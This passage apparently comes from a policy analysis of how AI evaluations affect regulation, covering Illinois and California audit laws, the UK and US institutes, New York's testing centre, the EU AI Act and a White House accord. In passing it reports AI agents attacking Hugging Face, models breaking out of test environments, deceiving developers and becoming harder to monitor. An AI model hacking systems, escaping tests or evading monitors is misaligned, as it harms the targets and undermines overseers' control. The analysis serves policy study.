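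A year earlier in California, doubts about the same market had led the committee to postpone audits until 2030, before they were dropped altogether. Didech had an interest in calling the market ready, and legislators did move the Illinois start date back from 2027. He also didn't credit METR, Apollo or any other evaluator by name, and the accounting firms he had in mind would exist without AI. But he would have struggled to answer TechNet if there had been no auditors to hire.

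Didech also used test results in his argument, alluding to Mythos, the model that Anthropic had kept from general release. In the same speech he cited real harms, including an attack on a water utility in which he said AI had played a part. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0. A rule that the leading companies opposed would be a harder test of what evaluators' work can achieve.

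The Illinois audit is limited because it checks whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. The law sets which subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides how much risk to accept. In the example of the 40 practice machines, suppose a developer promises extra safeguards only if a model breaks into 39 of them. A model that breaks into 26 would not trigger those safeguards, and an honest auditor would report full compliance.

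### Britain has an institute but no frontier AI law

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest public evaluators in the world. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding and now has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025 it had tested over 30 advanced models. It also publishes Inspect, free software that other evaluators use for their tests. Its findings on GPT-5.5's safeguards and GPT-6 Astra's behaviour are the kind of evidence Newsom said he wanted.

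In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 measures and found that Britain had adopted only one, the institute itself. They noted that draft legislation might appear within a few months, but in September 2026 the government still had no bill on the most advanced models.

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand, and said that it was instead building the capability to evaluate AI models. This closely fits the critics' prediction, since he presented testing as a substitute for legislation, at least for the time being.

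Sunak gave a second reason, a general preference for innovation over regulation. Without a taskforce to point to, he would probably have relied on that.

Labour, which formed the next government, took a different approach. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of his department. Under his plan, the voluntary scheme would provide the content of a compulsory one, as supporters of evaluations hope.

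The bill that ministers had announced didn't follow. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. If so, the institute's existence wasn't the main obstacle. Britain's experience shows that having a capable evaluator isn't enough to produce a law. To show that the institute stood in for a law under Labour, a critic would need a statement like Sunak's from Labour ministers, or evidence that the institute's work had persuaded them to drop the bill.

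### CAISI's change of name and mission

The American institute has had less money and a less settled purpose. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a fraction of the British budget. In August of that year it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release.

Developers of the most powerful models did have one binding duty at the time, which was to report certain safety test results to the federal government under President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute stayed in place and became CAISI that June.

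The centre's new mission kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and added the evaluation of foreign AI systems. It also included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This gives reason to doubt that building an evaluator builds support for stricter rules, since the same staff can test models for danger while their department argues against other countries' laws.

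At the federal level, the voluntary testing institute outlasted the mandatory reporting duty. Testing didn't necessarily cause the duty to disappear, because Trump had campaigned on revoking the order that imposed it. But the sequence does show that a voluntary institute can be easier to keep than a reporting duty when a new administration takes over, perhaps because companies and officials who dislike regulation still find it useful.

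CAISI's expertise has since supported a binding decision, the government's order on Fable 5. Without CAISI's tests of the new safeguards, officials would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of the repair or leave the order in force. CAISI could not impose the order itself, and the president's voluntary review scheme did not give it that power.

### New York starts its own testing centre

New York launched a state-run AI testing programme in November 2026, which Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the first in the nation. Governor Kathy Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". More than 80 scientists will contribute to a centre at Binghamton University, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations.

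New York passed the RAISE Act first and set up its evaluation centre almost a year later, the opposite order from Britain. The Act therefore didn't depend on the centre, though later amendments might draw on its findings, since part of the centre's job is to provide evidence for public officials.

The centre is seriously limited because it can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act won't give it access to unreleased models. Its scientists could run the test on the 40 practice machines only with a model that anyone can buy, and they would learn very little about what the model could do without its safeguards.

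Even so, public employees who lack access can say so publicly, and they don't risk losing a developer's goodwill the way METR or Apollo might. The FDA's staff did something similar with their "Chamber of Horrors". If the centre reported which questions it couldn't answer and what access it would have needed, New York's legislators would have a concrete amendment to consider.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

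The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested whether evaluators could respond quickly. By 26 August, about six weeks later, METR and Redwood Research had investigated and published reports, and OpenAI had published its own. METR studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Few organisations could have carried out that investigation. An investigator has to interpret records from many agents at once and judge whether the agents' written reasoning explains their actions. METR and Redwood had people with those skills because they had spent years testing models and the systems that monitor them. A government that wanted an official investigation would probably have had to hire from the same small group. This is good evidence for the supporters' claim that evaluations build skills that stricter rules will need.

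This case is weaker evidence about law. The investigators got access because OpenAI allowed it, and another developer might have refused. Critics can also point out that the attack grew out of an evaluation, the same practice that had trained the investigators.

The attack can't have caused the Illinois law either, since Pritzker signed it five days before the attack began. California's auditor laws came in September, but both bills were already moving through the legislature.

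SB 53 was in force at the time, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The July 2025 draft covered a loss of control that damaged property, but the signed version covers one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, which may or may not describe what the agents did. Within weeks, METR and Redwood could explain much of what happened, but California had no clear right to be told. Legislators could fix that by restoring the property-damage wording and requiring developers to let a qualified outsider investigate.

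## The questions applied to the EU AI Act and the White House accord

California had no clear right to be told about the attack on Hugging Face, but the European Commission, the European Union's executive, heard about it early. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. The US government has relied instead on a one-page promise that six companies signed at the White House in September. The two schemes are nearly opposite in legal force, which makes them a good test of the seven questions.

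### What the AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. Under Article 55, developers of these models must:

- evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on the model;
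- assess and reduce the risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the models from theft and other security threats.

The Act gives developers duties but doesn't set a score that a model must stay below. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Each developer that signs must write a safety framework, divide risks into tiers, justify which risks it will accept, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must finish a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. If the risks are unacceptable by its own criteria, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

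In the example of the 40 practice machines, a developer could still promise extra safeguards only for a model that breaks into 39 of them, as it could under the Illinois law. But it would have to justify that figure to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office sees the unredacted framework and could reject the figure, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has obeyed the Act.

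Signatories must also use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that a developer can skip this step if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Otherwise it must give evaluators good access, including the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. This covers much of what testers need to rule out weak elicitation. However, the exception for a failed search could apply often, since outside evaluators are scarce.

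Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, and companies that refuse must prove their compliance another way and can expect closer checks.

A developer that breaks the rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million. The European Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU.

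### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned training data and copyright. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but a developer can be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer.

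In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, and it later sent more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

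The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks aren't enough. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), models on the market before August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until August 2027.

Staff numbers may limit what the Office can do if talks fail. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that over 40 people work in the Office's AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety and compliance units had a combined 71 people in August, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Those posts would bring the total to about 111, but Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least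 200 people in the two units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can't impose fines, already has more than 100 technical staff.

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, supports its work on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but many of the people who could do this already work for evaluators or developers.

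### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

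- Internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from hacking.
- An internal team that checks those controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

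The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and no court can enforce it. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

The auditor checks only whether a control operates as intended, and a control can do so and still be inadequate. Suppose a developer designs its monitor to raise an alarm only when an agent enters a bank's computers. If the agent enters a hospital's computers and no alarm sounds, an honest auditor could still report that the monitor worked as intended.

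By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with embedded evaluators, a partial step towards the third layer. But Amodei and Altman had promised 17 days before the accord to admit such evaluators, so the accord can't have prompted those promises. There is no clear public record of a comparable new agreement at Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. Those four companies' next actions would be better evidence of the accord's effect.

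### The answers side by side

| Question | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Can the evaluation support the decision that rests on it? | Partly: a bad result can justify more safeguards, but developers also use good results to argue that a risk is acceptable | Hardly applies: the accord ties no decision to a result |
| Who pays the evaluator, grants access and controls publication? | Developers choose their outside evaluators, but the Commission has its own right of access | Each developer settles all three with the evaluator it chooses |
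| How are results read in the news and by the public? | Too early to say, and the public gets summaries at most | One signatory already offers the accord as a reason for confidence |
| Does a bad result change what the developer does? | It must, but nobody has yet tested this against an unwilling developer | The companies promise to fix problems, and judge for themselves whether they have |
| Does the legal text let the rule be tightened later? | Yes, so far mostly through interpretation | There is no legal text to tighten, and nothing in the accord bars a stricter law |
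| Does a mild scheme take the place of a stricter one? | Little sign of it, though the Code could come to replace independent judgement under the Act | A real risk, but no bill is known to have failed because of it |
| Have AI evaluations so far led to stricter law or stood in for it? | They shaped the Code more than the Act | Neither yet |

Based on these answers, the European scheme is more likely to strengthen governance than to entrench a weak rule. The accord is more likely to delay a federal law than to lead to one, but the evidence for this is weaker because it is mostly statements the signatories made when they signed the accord.

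EU negotiators agreed on the Act's model rules in December 2023, only three months after Anthropic published the first safety framework, so evaluators' work on such frameworks can't have done much to produce the legal duty. That work had far more influence on the Code, which requires frameworks with risk tiers and matching safeguards, much like those that companies had already written for themselves.

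### Does the Act reach tests inside a company?

An exemption in the Act may determine whether a bad result has consequences in Europe. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test environment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

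Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code somewhat supports this argument, because its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development. But a voluntary code probably can't extend a statute to activities the statute exempts. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model involved was already on sale in the EU, or if the incidents revealed a weakness in models on sale.

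If the developers are right, the Act will miss harm from models that a company is still using only internally. If the Commission is right, European officials will be able to investigate a dangerous incident even when nobody was hurt, a power that California lacks.

### Who checks the developers' figures?

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, says that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about evaluation results and the computing power they use.

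The Commission already has the legal right to check a developer's results by testing the model itself. If a developer reported that its model broke into 10 of the 40 machines, the Commission could demand access, rerun the test, and ask for an explanation if the model broke into 26. It wouldn't need to repeat every test, because a few unpredictable checks each year would make false reports risky. A staff of 71 might manage that, but they could hardly examine every major release in depth.

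The public will be able to check much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers should publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where these are needed to reduce risks, but "similarly safe or safer" models can be exempt. A newspaper might therefore report that a model "complies with EU rules" without knowing what any evaluator found.

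### How the Code can become stricter

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office should encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code as appropriate. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dealt with later revision only in an appendix of recommendations to the Office. Formal revision would also be awkward because the Code is voluntary, so a company that disliked the new text could decline to sign it. The company would still have to obey the Act, but the Office would lose a common format for comparing developers.

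The Office has instead begun to interpret the existing text more strictly. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, it discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer judge its model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and if they meet strict standards of evidence. A strict reading would limit how far OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could rely on clauses in their own frameworks that tie precautions to what rivals do.

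In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applied the same approach to the Code's rule on who inside a company must manage risk. It interpreted the rule from its wording, related law and purpose, and turned it into a detailed checklist. This approach fits the Code, because signatories agree to interpret it according to its purpose and often to adopt "at least the state of the art". As testing methods improve, that phrase should require more of developers without any new text.

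Interpretation also has limits, because a developer that disagrees can take the Commission to court, and judges may prefer the Act's literal wording. Politicians can also loosen the Act directly, and have already postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes, however, that the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

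### Is anyone using the accord against a law?

On the day of the signing, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The vice president was presenting the accord as an alternative to regulation in general. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a post in which Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology will work as intended. He wrote this before auditors could have checked anything under the accord.

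The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are a reason to take such statements seriously. In those experiments, voluntary programmes reduced demand for law most when a whole industry joined. The accord covers most of the leading American developers.

But there is no clear public example of an official or signatory citing the accord as a reason to reject a particular bill. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Seven weeks after the signing, Representative Trahan released the version of her plan that would let states go beyond the federal standard, so the accord evidently didn't persuade her to ask for less. By then, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises. From January,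 Trump's party won't control which bills come to a vote, though he can still veto them.

The companies may also need a statute, which could protect joint work on safety standards from antitrust claims in a way that the accord can't. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

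### What supporters and critics would dispute

A supporter of the European scheme would say the table gives too much weight to the lack of fines. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before it could fine them, and talks may have changed their practices in ways outsiders can't see. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, though they acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

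Campaigners for stricter rules would object to the claim that a bad result under the Code "must" change what a developer does, because the developer writes the criteria for what counts as bad. Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it went well beyond the Act. A company that shares that view would see the AI Office's flexible interpretation as a fault, because a signatory can be held to duties it didn't expect.

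Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the model rules until more than five years later, whereas the accord took effect as soon as the companies signed it. Under the accord, Meta also promised an outside auditor, after refusing the European Code. If Meta keeps that promise, the accord will have achieved something the Code couldn't.

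A critic would point out that President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies in July and September 2023, and that Congress still hadn't made them law three years later. But California's SB 53 did turn some of those promises into legal duties. So voluntary commitments can lead to law, but here the law came from a state, and the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

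### What would change the verdicts

The Commission could settle the largest doubt about its scheme by testing a model, finding an unacceptable risk and making an unwilling developer add safeguards or withdraw the model. A court ruling that the Act doesn't cover internal tests would count heavily against the scheme, because a developer could then run its most dangerous models for months without answering to the Commission for them.

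A weak technical standard would also do damage. Developers can rely on the Code only until the EU has a formal European standard for these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code already gives signatories a presumption of conformity, but the Code's wording is more cautious, and the Act reserves that presumption for formal standards. If a standard named today's tests and thresholds, companies that met it would be presumed to comply with the Act even after the tests had gone out of date, so officials should watch who writes the standard.

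The accord would look much better if Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI appointed outside auditors who were free to publish, and better still if Congress used the four layers as the starting point for a law with penalties. The FRONTIER Act already contains many of the same ideas. An early sign may come around the start of February 2027, when the federal Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The accord will have served as a first draft of a law if the report recommends making the auditor compulsory. But if the White House or the signatories cite the accord to support a federal ceiling on state laws, it will have helped block rules that states such as Illinois have shown they can pass.
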